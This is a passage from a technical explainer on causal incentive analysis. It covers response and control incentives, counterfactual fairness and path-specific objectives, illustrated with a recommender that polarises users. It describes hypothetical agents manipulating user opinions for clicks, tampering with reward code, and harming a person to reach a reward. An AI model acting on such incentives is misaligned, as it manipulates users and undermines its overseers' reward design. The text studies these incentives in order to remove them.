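In the definition of a response incentive, only the part about incentives mentions optimal policies, so only that part needs a utility. The part about responding compares two runs of one policy with the same noise, one with an intervention and one without. This comparison requires only the policy's mechanism, and modelling the policy as fixed loses nothing because the definition already holds it fixed. In their blog series, Everitt and colleagues call such interventions "post-policy interventions", meaning that the agent cannot adopt a new policy in response to them.

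A policy can fail to respond to a variable that has a response incentive, and it can respond to a variable that has none. If clicks are the utility, D = S is the only optimal policy, so S has a response incentive. But if training produced "always political" instead, that policy would not respond to S. If the utility is constant, every policy is optimal, including "always political", so S has no response incentive, but the policy D = S still responds to S.

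Value of information doesn't guarantee a response incentive either. In the encryption example, the best recommender decodes E with the key K and then matches the user's interest. It would lose 0.05 without K. But intervening on K before the encryption also changes E, so decoding still gives the same S and the post never changes.

Response incentives also have a graphical test. It uses the minimal reduction of the diagram, which is the graph left after removing every information link from a nonrequisite observation. A graph with one decision admits a response incentive on X if and only if the minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to D (Theorem 12).

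The proof that the test never wrongly rules out an incentive relies on the existence of an optimal policy that ignores all nonrequisite observations. Such a policy can be constructed by taking any optimal policy and replacing each nonrequisite observation with a fixed value that could occur. These observations carry no further information about the utility, so the new policy is also optimal. If X can reach the decision only through them, the new policy doesn't respond to X, so not all optimal policies respond to X.

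Both the graphical test and the definition give only a yes or no answer. For example, the designers of an AI system might want it to respond to a shutdown command. A policy that speeds up when it receives the command does respond, but not in the way they wanted.

### The grade predictor

Everitt and colleagues apply these tests to an imaginary university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The model takes each applicant's gender and high school as inputs, and its utility is the accuracy of its predictions. In this example, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects the grade. Gender affects only the prediction, and only because it is an input.

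High school is requisite because it carries information about the grade. Gender is nonrequisite because its only path to accuracy runs through the prediction. The minimal reduction therefore drops the link from gender but keeps the one from high school. This leaves the path from race through high school to the prediction, so the graph admits a response incentive on race but not on gender.

The university could remove the possible incentive on race by withholding the high school from the predictor. Race could then have value of information, because a predictor without the school could use race to guess what kind of education an applicant had. Everitt and colleagues warn that a system can sometimes infer race from unexpected correlations with its remaining inputs.

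| Attribute | Value of information | Response incentive | Causal ancestor of the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, when the predictor sees high school | Ruled out | Possible | Yes |
| Race, when high school is withheld | Possible | Ruled out | No |
| Gender, in either case | Ruled out | Ruled out | Yes |

Without a utility node, we can't identify nonrequisite observations, so we can't construct the minimal reduction. The only graphical test left is whether an attribute is an ancestor of the decision (last column). If it isn't, no policy can respond to it. This test still shows that withholding high school blocks the influence of race, but it can't show that high school is useful for accurate prediction while gender isn't.

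### Counterfactual fairness

With the predictor's actual function, we can check how it treats race and gender. Kusner and colleagues proposed a criterion in 2017 called counterfactual fairness. A policy π is counterfactually fair with respect to a sensitive attribute A if

Pr_π(D_{a′} = d | pa, a) = Pr_π(D = d | pa, a)

for every decision d, every pair of attribute values a and a′, and all inputs pa that can occur together with a. In other words, among applicants with the same attribute and inputs, each prediction must be as likely as it would have been if their attribute had been different.

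This is a property of a single policy, and its formula contains no utility. To test the predictor for gender, the university can change the gender in an application and rerun the predictor, because gender affects nothing else. To test it for race, the university also needs to know which high school the applicant would have attended if their race had been different. That information has to come from a causal model of how students end up at different schools, because the predictor's code doesn't contain it.

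A policy can respond to a sensitive attribute and still be counterfactually fair. Suppose the sensitive attribute S in the recommender is political interest. Policy B, from the discussion of path-specific effects, shows political posts to uninterested users when the coin lands heads and to interested users when it lands tails. This policy responds to S, but it is counterfactually fair because every user has a 50% chance of a political post, whether or not they are interested in politics.

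By Everitt and colleagues' Theorem 14, A has a response incentive exactly when no optimal policy is counterfactually fair with respect to A. One direction is simple. If A has no response incentive, some optimal policy doesn't respond to A, so that policy is counterfactually fair.

For the other direction, suppose some optimal policy is fair but randomises. All the actions it might take in a given situation must be equally good, or it wouldn't be optimal. We can therefore put the actions in a fixed order and always take the first one that the policy might have chosen. This new policy is still optimal, and it doesn't respond to the attribute A because fairness ensures that changing A doesn't change which actions the original policy might choose.

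Everitt and colleagues suggest using the same approach for other definitions of fairness. A type of unfairness is incentivised if every optimal policy has it. A bare mechanism lets us check whether one policy is unfair, but not whether the unfairness results from the objective or is specific to that policy. If all optimal predictors are unfair with respect to race, training another one on the same inputs is unlikely to help, so the university would have to change the inputs or the objective.

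### Can we assume that trained policies are nearly optimal?

If training on a known objective brings a policy close to the optimum, perhaps it doesn't matter whether the policy has a utility of its own, because the objective's incentives will predict the policy's behaviour.

No policy that ignores S can earn more than 0.60 in clicks, so a recommender that earns 0.62 must be using S. We can conclude this without looking inside the recommender or assuming that it is trying to get clicks. In general, a policy must be using an input if it falls short of the optimum by less than that input's value of information.

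But the policy may have to be very close to the optimum. "Always political" achieves 92% of the best possible click rate without using S. If polarisation raised the click rate by 0.39 instead of 0.3, observing S would be worth only 0.005, and "always political" would achieve more than 99% of the optimum. The graph is the same in both cases, so it can't show how close to the optimum the policy must be. Carey acknowledges that the graphical criteria don't indicate how strong an incentive is. He adds that no one has yet established how often the incentives that a graph allows are actually present.

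Near-optimality is even less useful for showing that a policy *doesn't* respond to something. Suppose the recommender also receives the user's browser font, which is unrelated to their interests and clicks. The font is nonrequisite, so it can't have a response incentive. But training might produce a recommender that follows D = S for most users and shows political posts to everyone with one rare font. If 1% of users have that font, the half of them who are uninterested in politics click at a rate of 0.4 instead of 0.5, and the average click rate falls by only 0.0005, to 0.6495. The rarer the font, the smaller the loss, so no score below the optimum can rule out this kind of response.

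Even an optimal policy can respond to an irrelevant input when two actions are equally good. For instance, if polarisation raised the click rate by 0.4, the recommender could choose posts for uninterested users according to their font without losing any clicks.

The graphical tests are conclusive only when they rule out an incentive, but in that case we can't infer what the trained policy does from its near-optimality. To show that a policy must use an input, we need to know how much the input is worth, which depends on the model's functions as well as its graph.

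In the university's case, the diagram shows before any training that a predictor can be as accurate as possible without responding to gender. The university has to test the trained predictor to find out whether it does respond to gender.

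## Value of control and instrumental control incentives

Value of information measures what an agent would gain from seeing a variable before it acts, and value of control measures what it would gain from also setting that variable.

### The best score with control over a variable

Everitt and colleagues define value of control using soft interventions. Let g^X be the new function for X, and let U_{g^X} be the utility in the model with that function in place. A variable X other than the decision has positive value of control if

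max_π 𝔼_π[U] < max_{π, g^X} 𝔼_π[U_{g^X}].

The agent chooses only its policy on the left side, but chooses both its policy and the function for X on the right. The value of control is the difference between the two sides.

Suppose clicks are the recommender's utility. Without control over how users form opinions, its expected click rate is 0.65. With that control, it would polarise everyone and still match posts to interests, so every user would click at a rate of 0.80. The value of controlling opinion is therefore 0.15. All of the gain comes from uninterested users, who would click on neutral posts at a rate of 0.80 instead of 0.50.

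Control of the initial interest S is also worth 0.15, because a recommender that could make every user interested in politics would show them all political posts and get the same 0.80. But no post can change an interest the user had before seeing it. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program that would always gain from controlling whether its opponent resigns immediately, even if no move could bring that about.

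Everitt and colleagues prove (Theorem 16) that a graph with one decision admits positive value of control for X if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to a utility node, possibly through the decision. The minimal reduction is the graph without information links from nonrequisite observations. Their earlier paper on the calorie recommender distinguishes direct control, which bypasses the decision, from control that improves the agent's information. For example, the system would exert direct control by making the user exercise more, and would improve its information by updating the step counter's firmware, which would let it recommend calories more accurately.

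The encrypted signal E from the previous section works like the firmware. Without the key K, the recommender's best policy is "always political", with a click rate of 0.60. If the recommender could make E equal S, it could match posts to interests and raise the rate to 0.65, so the value of controlling E is 0.05.

A variable can also be useful to observe but not to control, or the reverse. Dirty gym clothes are evidence of exercise, so the calorie recommender might gain from observing them, but dirtying someone's clothes doesn't improve their fitness. Conversely, facts about the tracker's designer add nothing once the system observes the firmware, but a more skilful designer would have built a better tracker.

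A bare mechanism has no utility to maximise, so it has no value of control. An engineer can still polarise every user while keeping the policy D = S fixed. The click rate then rises from 0.65 to 0.80, the share of polarised users rises from 0.5 to 1, and the share of matches stays at 1. The engineer has to decide that clicks are the outcome to measure. The gain in clicks equals the value of control only because D = S is still the best policy when everyone is polarised. For an optimal policy, gains measured this way can fall short of the value of control but never exceed it, since value of control also allows the policy to adapt. For example, "always political" ignores E, so rewiring E under that policy produces no gain, although the value of control for E is 0.05.

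### Influence that the agent already has

An instrumental control incentive concerns variables that the agent can actually affect. In Everitt and colleagues' Definition 17, X has such an incentive in a decision context pa_D (one set of values for the decision's inputs) if, for all optimal policies π*,

𝔼_{π*}[U_{X_d} | pa_D] ≠ 𝔼_{π*}[U | pa_D].

X_d is the value X would take if the decision were d. U_{X_d} is the utility if X took that value while everything else that depends on the decision still received the action the policy actually chose.

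The printed formula doesn't specify d. Carey and colleagues had done so a year earlier, requiring that, for every optimal policy, the two sides differ for some context with positive probability and some alternative decision d. Their version lets the context vary from one optimal policy to another, while the later one ties the incentive to a particular context. The recommender has only one optimal policy for clicks, so this difference doesn't matter here.

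In their blog series, Everitt and colleagues explain the nested response by imagining two copies of the agent's decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy changes the agent's utility, X has an instrumental control incentive.

For an interested user, the trained recommender shows a political post. If that post is kept for matching but the user's opinion forms as if the post had been neutral, the click rate is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 instead of 0.8, so opinion has an instrumental control incentive. This difference is a natural indirect effect, with the policy's own choice as the reference. For an uninterested user, the recommender shows a neutral post. If that post is kept for matching but the opinion forms as if the post had been political, the click rate rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

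In the second calculation, the incentive exists because the definition requires only that the two expected utilities differ. The trained recommender still doesn't polarise uninterested users at all, because the only post that could do so would gain 0.3 through opinion and lose 0.4 by failing to match. The incentive also doesn't mean that influence over opinion shaped the policy, since D = S would still be the best policy for clicks if posts had no effect on opinion.

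The definition needs such an artificial hypothetical because these incentives are hard to characterise by behaviour, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in the same post. The agent already influences the variable, and giving it full control would only measure value of control again.

### A path from the decision through the variable

The graphical test is simpler. By Theorem 18, a graph with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node:

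D ⇢ X ⇢ U.

X can also be the utility node at the end of the path. The test for an instrumental control incentive doesn't require the minimal reduction, unlike the test for value of control. The reduction removes only information links, which lead into the decision, and a path that starts at the decision can't return to it in a graph without cycles.

Carey and colleagues prove that there can be an instrumental control incentive on X only if a path runs from the decision through X to the utility. If the decision can't affect X, then X_d equals X. If X can't affect the utility, changing X doesn't change the utility. In either case the two expectations are equal under every policy, optimal or not. To show that such a path makes an incentive possible, they build a model in which each variable on the path copies the one before it and all other variables are zero. The utility then equals the decision,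 so the only optimal policy is D = 1, and setting X to the value it would take under D = 0 lowers the utility from 1 to 0.

The recommender's variables show how value of control differs from an instrumental control incentive. The figures for clicks assume that C could be set to 0.8, the highest value its formula allows.

| Variable | Value of control, if clicks are the utility | Instrumental control incentive, if clicks are the utility | Value of control, if matches are the utility | Instrumental control incentive, if matches are the utility |
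|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial interest (S) | 0.15 | No | 0 | No |
| Opinion (O) | 0.15 | Yes | 0 | No |
| Clicks (C) | 0.15 | Yes | 0 | No |
| Match (M) | 0 | No | 0 | Yes |

Any graph that admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable other than the decision also admits positive value of control for that variable. The incentive requires a directed path from the decision through the variable to utility, and value of control requires only the part from the variable to utility. A particular model on such a graph can still have the incentive without positive value of control. For example, when matches are the utility, M has an instrumental control incentive but no value of control, because the recommender already matches every post and more control over M would not increase utility.

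A designer can remove the incentive by breaking either half of the path. Everitt and colleagues describe a question-answering system that earns a reward for correct answers. People read its answers, so predicting that a company will go bankrupt could frighten investors and cause the bankruptcy. Stuart Armstrong's "counterfactual oracle" tosses a biased coin for each question. On heads, people read the answer, but the reward is always zero, so the state of the world doesn't affect it. On tails, the system earns 1 or −1 depending on whether the answer turns out to be correct, but nobody reads the answer, so it doesn't affect the state of the world. Neither case leaves a complete path from the answer through the world to the reward.

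### The older names

Both concepts have changed names, and the old names are easy to confuse. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues called positive value of control an "intervention incentive". The 2019 definition compares the same two maxima, but an intervention replaces a variable's conditional probabilities instead of its function in a SCIM. The graphical test is the same.

Carey and colleagues objected that intervention incentives include outcomes the agent can't bring about, like the chess opponent's resignation, and so overstate what shapes its policy. They introduced the "control incentive", which also requires that the decision can affect the variable. The 2021 paper renamed this the instrumental control incentive, because the definition excludes side effects. Every optimal policy may change a variable in the same way without there being an instrumental control incentive on it. Carey's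 thesis adds a broader concept, the impact incentive, which covers both instrumental influence and side effects.

### One policy, two utilities

The definition of an instrumental control incentive uses the utility twice, first to identify the optimal policies and then as the outcome at the end of the path. We might be able to avoid the first use by examining only the trained policy. The second use is harder to replace, as the recommender example shows.

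1. If clicks (C) are the utility, D = S is the only optimal policy, because every user clicks more on a matching post than on the other one.
2. If matches (M) are the utility, D = S is again the only optimal policy, since it scores 1 for every user and the other post always scores 0.
3. Opinion has an instrumental control incentive if clicks are the utility, but not if matches are, because no path leads from O to M.
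4. Inserting D = S produces the same SCM in both cases, with the same variables, functions and noise.

Therefore no calculation on that SCM alone can determine whether opinion has an instrumental control incentive, because the SCM is the same in both cases but the correct answer differs. The same is true of value of control, which is 0.15 for opinion in one case and 0 in the other.

More data would not help, because we have already assumed that the analyst knows every function and can work out every potential response. The effect of a political post on clicks through opinion is 0.3 for every user, whichever variable is the utility. Without a utility node, the model can't show whether this effect is a means to an end.

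M corresponds to a remedy that Carey and colleagues propose for removing the incentive to influence opinions, which is to reward a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. In our example, a prediction that leaves out the post's effect on opinion is 0.1 + 0.4·M, so maximising it is the same as maximising matches.

Suppose one platform trains on actual clicks and another adopts this remedy. Both end up with D = S and polarise half of their users. Polarisation helps the recommender earn its reward on the first platform and is a side effect on the second. In this example, removing the incentive did not help the users. Carey and colleagues similarly warn that the absence of an incentive on one variable has little practical meaning if an incentive on another variable, acting as its proxy, leads to the same decisions.

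Everitt and colleagues (2019) make part of this argument using university admissions. The University of California, Berkeley, had admitted a higher proportion of men than women, largely because women applied to more competitive departments. They imagine two universities that both consider an applicant's choice of department. One wants the right number of students in each department, while the other secretly wants to skew the balance of men and women and uses department as a proxy for gender. The causal path from gender to admission is the same at both, but only the second university may benefit from knowing an applicant's gender. Everitt and colleagues concede that an outsider might be unable to discover a university's objective, but say that incentive analysis has an advantage in machine learning because we know what the system is trained to optimise. Someone who receives only the trained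 policy loses this advantage because the policy comes without its training objective.

### Dropping the label from the test

Could we keep the graphical test but drop the requirement that the path end at a utility node? The test would then be whether the decision affects some outcome through X.

Every variable that the decision affects passes this test, because X can serve as its own outcome. In the recommender, O, C and M all pass, and only S fails. The numerical definition has the same problem. With X in place of U, it compares 𝔼[X_d | pa_D] with 𝔼[X | pa_D], which only tests whether the decision changes the average of X. This is useful to know, but it doesn't distinguish means from side effects.

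Requiring the outcome to be a different variable from X doesn't fix the test, because the result would then depend on which downstream variables the modeller included. Opinion would pass because it affects clicks, but clicks and matches would fail because nothing in the model depends on them. Clicks would pass if the modeller added advertising revenue that depends on them, and matches would pass if the modeller added a log that records each one.

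### Keeping every candidate, or only those that fit

A more careful approach is to treat each outcome in turn as the utility and report the incentives relative to it. Opinion has an instrumental control incentive relative to clicks and to the absence of polarisation (1 − O), but not relative to matches. All three statements are true, and an analyst with the full SCM can compute them if they know which variable is the decision and what it may depend on.

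Such a list can settle a question when the answer is the same for every entry. Initial interest, for example, has no instrumental control incentive relative to any outcome, because posts can't affect it. For opinion, the answer differs between entries, so the list gives only conditional answers. The list also can't be complete, since a utility may be any function of the variables. Subtracting 0.3·O from the click rate, for instance, gives a utility relative to which opinion has no incentive.

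We could shorten the list by discarding every utility for which the trained policy isn't optimal. Since the recommender follows D = S, this would remove 1 − O, whose best policy is "always neutral", and O, whose best policy is "always political". But C and M would both remain. A match is worth 0.4 in clicks and polarisation only 0.3, so the effect on opinion never changes which post is best for a user. Rating the two by how well they predict the recommender's choices doesn't distinguish them either, because both predict the same post for every user.

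Many other utilities also make D = S optimal. One family is M + k·O, where k is the weight on polarisation. For an interested user, a political post scores 1 + k and a neutral one scores 0. For an uninterested user, a neutral post scores 1 and a political one scores k. So D = S is the only optimal policy for every k between −1 and 1.

| Weight on polarisation (k) | Best policy | Instrumental control incentive on opinion | Value of control of opinion | What the agent would do with that control |
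|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (equivalent to clicks) | D = S | Yes | 0.375 | Polarise everyone |
| 0 (matches) | D = S | No | 0 | Nothing to gain |
| −0.5 | D = S | Yes | 0.25 | Polarise no one |

(The 0.375 in the first row is the earlier 0.15 on a different scale, as the click rate is 0.1 plus 0.4 times this utility.)

Only k = 0 removes the incentive on opinion, but a designer gets exactly that value by leaving opinion out of the objective, as in the remedy of rewarding predicted clicks. We therefore can't conclude that the incentive is almost certainly present, as we reasonably could if k were drawn at random from the whole range. When k is negative, the incentive is to prevent polarisation, even though the recommender still polarises half of its users for the sake of matching. Saying that the incentive is probably present would therefore not distinguish a system that gains from polarising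 people from one that loses by it.

The filter can also discard the actual training objective, because it assumes that the trained policy is optimal. Suppose a platform trains on clicks and ends up with the policy "always political", which scores 0.60 when the best possible score is 0.65. The filter would discard clicks and keep polarisation.

Including the network's activations in the model does not guarantee a way around this argument. Two networks trained on different objectives could follow D = S and still have different activations. Their models would then differ, and the fourth premise would fail for that pair. But both objectives could also produce the same network, since one that passes its input straight to its output is optimal for both clicks and matches. The argument would then apply to the larger model too.

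C and M have different optimal policies in other circumstances. If polarisation raised the click rate by 0.5 instead of 0.3, "always political" would be the best policy for clicks, while D = S would still be best for matches. The trained recommender would keep following D = S after this change, whichever objective it was trained on, so the platform would have to retrain it to see a difference.

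## Path-specific objectives

Rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted from users' original opinions is a special case of a method from Farquhar and colleagues. They mark part of the environment as something the agent should not use to earn reward, then train the agent only on the effects of its actions that do not pass through that part. Everitt and colleagues suggest this method for content recommenders.

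### Delicate states

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the environment delicate if it is subtle and manipulable. It is subtle if designers would struggle to write a reward for it, and manipulable if deliberate action on it could easily do harm.

A state can be subtle for several reasons. People may disagree about which values are better, or think it wrong to rank them at all, as with political beliefs. Even where a ranking exists, designers may not trust themselves to write it down correctly. The law may forbid the reward, for example because deliberately moving an asset's price may count as market manipulation. Designers may also want to keep roles separate, just as we expect judges to apply the law without regard to political consequences. Finally, some rewards can't be enforced. If the delicate state is the code that calculates the reward, an agent that tampers with the code may also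 remove the penalty for tampering.

Leaving the delicate state out of the reward formula does not remove the incentive to influence it. Suppose a platform rewards its recommender for each visit, regardless of users' opinions. If polarised users visit more often, polarising them still increases the recommender's reward.

### Scoring an action along permitted paths

The formal setting is a Markov decision process, in which an agent acts at each time step and the next state depends only on the current state and action. Farquhar and colleagues split the state into a delicate part Z and a "robust" part, which contains everything else. Their Definition 5.1 gives a score to each candidate action a at time t. To compute it, the designer must supply

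- a subgraph G′, containing the arrows along which effects count,
- a policy π for all later actions, which represents what the agent currently expects to do in the future, and
- a default action ā, for comparison.

Filling in π leaves only one open decision, so the definitions for single decisions apply. The score is

PSO(a) = SE_{G′}(a, ā; U, ε),

where U is the total reward, ε is the noise, and SE_{G′} is the path-specific effect of replacing ā with a.

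The recommender makes only one decision, so it needs no π. Let the default be a neutral post, and let G′ omit the arrow from the post to the user's opinion. A political post then scores its direct effect on clicks, which is 0.4 for an interested user and −0.4 for an uninterested one. A neutral post scores 0 for both, so the best policy is D = S.

Proposition 1 covers the general case. It removes every arrow into the delicate state from the current action and from all later actions. It also removes the arrows into the delicate state from the robust state, because an action could otherwise reach Z indirectly. For example, a post might make a user more loyal to the platform, and more time on the platform might change the user's preferences. The proposition then makes two claims:

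1. The remaining graph admits no instrumental control incentive on Z, because no directed path leads from the action to Z.
2. Up to a constant, the score equals U_{π, Z_ā, a}. This is the total reward if the agent takes action a and then follows π, while the delicate state evolves as it would have done after ā.

The second claim holds because a path-specific effect is a difference between two rewards, and the reward under the default doesn't depend on a. Dropping the default reward therefore doesn't change the ranking of actions. In the recommender, the remaining term is 0.1 + 0.4·[D = S], the click formula with opinion held at its neutral-post value.

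Arrows *out* of the delicate state remain, so the agent can still respond to users' opinions as it finds them, and those opinions can still affect its reward.

The choice of default can change which policy is best. Suppose polarisation raises users' click rate by 0.5, but only on political posts, so the last term of the click formula is 0.5·D·O. With a neutral default, an uninterested user clicks at a rate of 0.1 on a political post and 0.5 on a neutral one, so D = S is still best. With a political default, the calculation treats every user as already polarised. An uninterested user's calculated click rate on a political post rises to 0.6, and the best policy becomes "always political", the same policy that ordinary training on clicks would produce. The political default therefore leads to a policy that polarises every user, even though neither version has an instrumental control incentive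 on opinion.

### Filling in the delicate state

The designer also has to estimate what Z would have been after the default action. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways.

| Method | Estimate of the delicate state | Example for the recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Simulate what would happen under a trusted default policy | The opinion the user would hold if the platform had kept its previous recommender |
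| State baseline | Apply a rule for how the state normally changes | The user's opinion, adjusted for the usual drift in public opinion |
| Fixed state | Keep the state at a recorded value | The opinion the user held before seeing the post |

"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" treats the policy baseline as the most principled option, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system. Using a fixed state requires only a record of that state, and works best where the state would have changed little anyway. With any method, the estimate of the state must not depend on anything the agent's action affects, or the agent will again have an incentive to influence the state. If the estimate uses the real dynamics under the agent's own policy, the result is the ordinary objective.

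The frozen model of users' opinions is a fixed-state method. Farquhar and colleagues also show that several proposals against reward tampering fit the same scheme, where the delicate state is the mechanism that produces the reward. In one, "decoupled approval", the agent receives feedback on a different action from the one it took.

### What remains after training

An auditor can measure a path-specific effect for any policy and any outcome, but a path-specific objective requires something to maximise it. The training process can do this, as can the system itself if it plans by searching for the best action while it runs. Once training has produced a fixed policy, the objective helps explain how the policy came about, but nothing maximises it when the policy runs.

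The policy D = S is optimal both for clicks and for 0.1 + 0.4·[D = S], so, as the previous section argued, an auditor who inspects the finished policy can't tell which objective produced it. Examining the real environment doesn't help either, because posts still change opinions and opinions still change clicks. Farquhar and colleagues therefore look for incentives in G′, the graph on which their agent is optimal. To know that G′ is the right graph, the auditor needs a record of how the platform trained the system.

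The two objectives sometimes lead to different policies. In the variant where polarisation adds 0.5 to the click rate, the policy that is optimal for the path-specific objective averages 0.75 clicks instead of 0.80 and polarises half as many users.

A comment under Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual Control Incentives* (2021) describes a larger gap. A site suggests five posts, one at a time, and the user leaves as soon as one fails to interest them. They click on a cat post with probability 50%. They click on a first panda post with probability 40%, but if they do, they become so fond of pandas that they click on every later panda post. Five panda posts earn 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts earn about 0.97. An agent that ignores the change in the user's taste expects only about 0.66 clicks from pandas, so it shows cats. An observer who knew these probabilities and saw the cat posts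 could conclude that the site's policy wasn't optimal for clicks, but the policy might still have come from click training that stopped short of the optimum.

### Two experiments from 2022

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the method in a small game in which an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream. The long path always gets it there, but the ice cream has melted by then and the reward is only 1. The short path gives a reward of 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can get past only by pushing them into a river. The person's position is the delicate state.

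| Agent | Behaviour | Average reward | Average reward with an 11-point penalty for barging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Takes the long way, unless it has barged the person by accident | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The path-specific agent evaluates its plans as if the person will stay where they are. On that assumption, barging doesn't open the short way, so the long way is best. If a random action pushes the person into the river, the agent then plans from the new state and takes the short way.

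In a game this simple, the designers could have written the penalty into the reward and trained a standard agent. They used the penalty only to judge the results, because the method is meant for cases where nobody knows how to write such a penalty. The low average reward is intended, because the reward leaves out something the designers care about.

The second test used Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's 2020 simulation of a recommender, mentioned earlier, in which users become more interested in whatever they see. A population of neural networks recommends articles, and users who click become more loyal and visit more often. The networks learn by gradient descent, and every ten steps, copies of the best networks replace the worst. Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust, so a recommender could still build loyalty by giving good service. They changed the score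 used to rank the networks, calculating it with preferences held at their starting values or at one of two other baselines.

They ran the simulation with 100 random seeds. After 2,000 steps, users' preferences had drifted less under all three versions of the path-specific objective than under ordinary training. The policy baseline, which used random recommendations as its default, did slightly better than the other two. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy was about the same, loyalty changed at about the same rate, and training took less than 15% longer.

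The drift did not stop, however, because even random recommendations cause some. Preferences moved faster when a recommender kept showing users the same topic, which accurate recommenders tend to do. An earlier method, which moves recommenders between groups of users during training, slowed drift at first because it slowed learning, but later it made the recommenders more accurate and increased the drift.

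The experiment measured the distance between users' starting and current preferences, which can be calculated without marking any node as a utility. This distance shows how much the recommenders changed their users. The claim that the recommenders had no incentive to do so comes from Proposition 1, and measuring drift alone couldn't have established it.

### Stability

Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the agent's side effects on the delicate state are harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call a state stable if *unmotivated* actions are unlikely to harm it. They compare this with the difference between safety and security in computing. Making users type "delete my_repo" before deleting a code repository prevents accidents but does not stop an attacker. A path-specific objective suits states with this kind of protection, because it is meant to remove the motive to attack and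 relies on the state being robust to accidents.

Farquhar and colleagues hypothesise that political beliefs are fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions and can think critically about them. The simulated preferences were not stable, and neither is opinion in our recommender, where showing interested users what they like polarises all of them. Farquhar and colleagues also give the example of a user who would be radicalised by the content they find most interesting.

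An engineer can check much of this on a fixed policy without a utility node, by measuring how far the policy moves the delicate state relative to a chosen baseline, and along which paths. They can repeat the test with random policies or with policies trained for unrelated tasks. One harmful result shows that the state isn't stable, but harmless results don't prove that it is, because stability is a claim about many possible policies, including untried ones. Farquhar and colleagues describe proving stability as an open challenge and expect the answer to be a matter of degree.

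Measuring drift also doesn't show whether the drift is bad. Engineers need a standard to judge that, and they lack one when the state is subtle. Farquhar and colleagues could not say what good behaviour towards their simulated users' preferences would have been. Such a standard would belong to the people judging the system, so engineers could apply it without marking a utility node for the policy. They do need a utility node to decide whether a harmful effect was unmotivated, because Farquhar and colleagues define motivated influence through incentives. If a deployed recommender polarises its users, engineers can't tell from the effect alone whether the state was unstable or the objective was wrong.

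### Proxies for the delicate state

The method can also fail because the agent has learned the wrong causal model. Armstrong and Gorman describe a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players to sell them weapons. A player who loses to someone with a flashy, expensive mace comes to overrate the mace and buys one. To prevent this, the designers tell the system to predict purchases as if the player's ranking of weapons had not changed.

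But watching the mace in use also teaches the player how to fight with it. In the system's data, players who have seen the mace both overrate it and know how to use it, while players who have seen a sword do neither. No player in the data has learned to use the mace but still ranks it correctly, so the ranking and the knowledge explain the purchases equally well. The remedy works if the system attributes the purchases to the ranking, but if it attributes them to the knowledge, holding the ranking fixed changes nothing and the system keeps promoting the mace.

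The same thing can happen to the recommender, because opinion always equals the post (O = D). The true formula, in which opinion adds 0.3, fits any log of posts, opinions and clicks exactly as well as one in which political posts add 0.3 directly. If the recommender learned the second formula, holding opinion fixed would not change its predictions, and its "path-specific" objective would be the ordinary click objective. The platform could tell the two formulas apart by giving some political posts a fact-check that prevents polarisation.

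More data might include a few of the missing cases, but Armstrong and Gorman warn that these could come from very unusual people. For example, an artist might buy the mace for its looks and not care how powerful it is. The system would then base its treatment of every player on the artist's behaviour.

Researchers who had developed the incentive concept replied to the post and agreed that an agent can influence a variable as a side effect without having a control incentive on it. The response to them was that the danger is greater, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. This seems right for agents that learn their causal model from data. Proposition 1 removes the incentive in a model with the correct functions, but an agent with a wrong model may be maximising something else. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this problem by working in simulations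 where they knew the functions. Outside a simulation, designers would also have to choose the variables, draw the graph, and find a way to observe states such as beliefs.

### Choosing policies under path constraints

Designers can keep the objective unchanged and forbid policies that have certain path-specific effects. Most work of this kind concerns fairness. Carey and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts car accidents from people's addresses. Race affects where people live, so it affects the prediction. Some people would accept this influence if it passes only through address, and a path constraint can allow it while forbidding influence through other paths.

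In *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2018) apply such constraints to decisions. One of their examples is a child-abuse hotline that must decide which calls to follow up with a visit. They want to prevent race from affecting the decision directly, while allowing an effect through behaviour that predicts abuse. They fit a model of a "fair world", which stays as close as possible to the data while keeping the forbidden effects at or near zero, and then look for the policy with the highest expected utility in that model. Real callers still come from the unfair world, so instead of using their recorded race and behaviour, the policy averages over these variables or replaces them with values drawn from the fair model.

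In a simulation with two decisions, the constraints lowered average utility from 7.22 to 6.10 under one learning method and from 7.62 to 6.27 under another. Both fair policies still achieved higher average utility than the decisions in the simulated data, which averaged 4.82.

Checking the constraint on the path from race to the decision doesn't require a utility. Nabi and colleagues also constrain the effect of race on the outcome, which is the utility here, but an auditor could measure that effect without marking the outcome as a utility. Choosing among the policies that pass does require one. Their real data on 5,278 criminal defendants contained nothing that corresponded to a utility, so they invented one. It adds 1 for releasing someone who doesn't reoffend, subtracts 1 for jailing anyone, and subtracts θ for releasing someone who reoffends. The best fair policy jailed fewer people than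 the risk scores in the data implied when θ was between 2 and 3, and more when θ was above 3.

Related work on prediction has the same requirement. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) derives exact formulas for the path-constrained predictor with the lowest mean squared error or cross-entropy, two standard measures of prediction error.

In the recommender, a rule that users' initial interest must not affect the posts they are shown would exclude D = S and its opposite. It would allow "always political", "always neutral" and any random mixture that treats both groups alike. The platform would choose "always political" if it wanted clicks and "always neutral" if it wanted to avoid polarisation. Because the rule does not restrict the post's influence on opinion, a platform that followed it and maximised clicks would go from polarising half of its users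 to polarising all of them.

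## Intention, instrumental goals, deception and harm

The causal definitions of intention, deception and harm all contain a utility. Harm is defined using the utility of the person affected, so it can still be assessed when a policy is modelled without a utility node. Intention can't be, because its definition, like that of deception, uses the system's own utility.

### What an agent acts for

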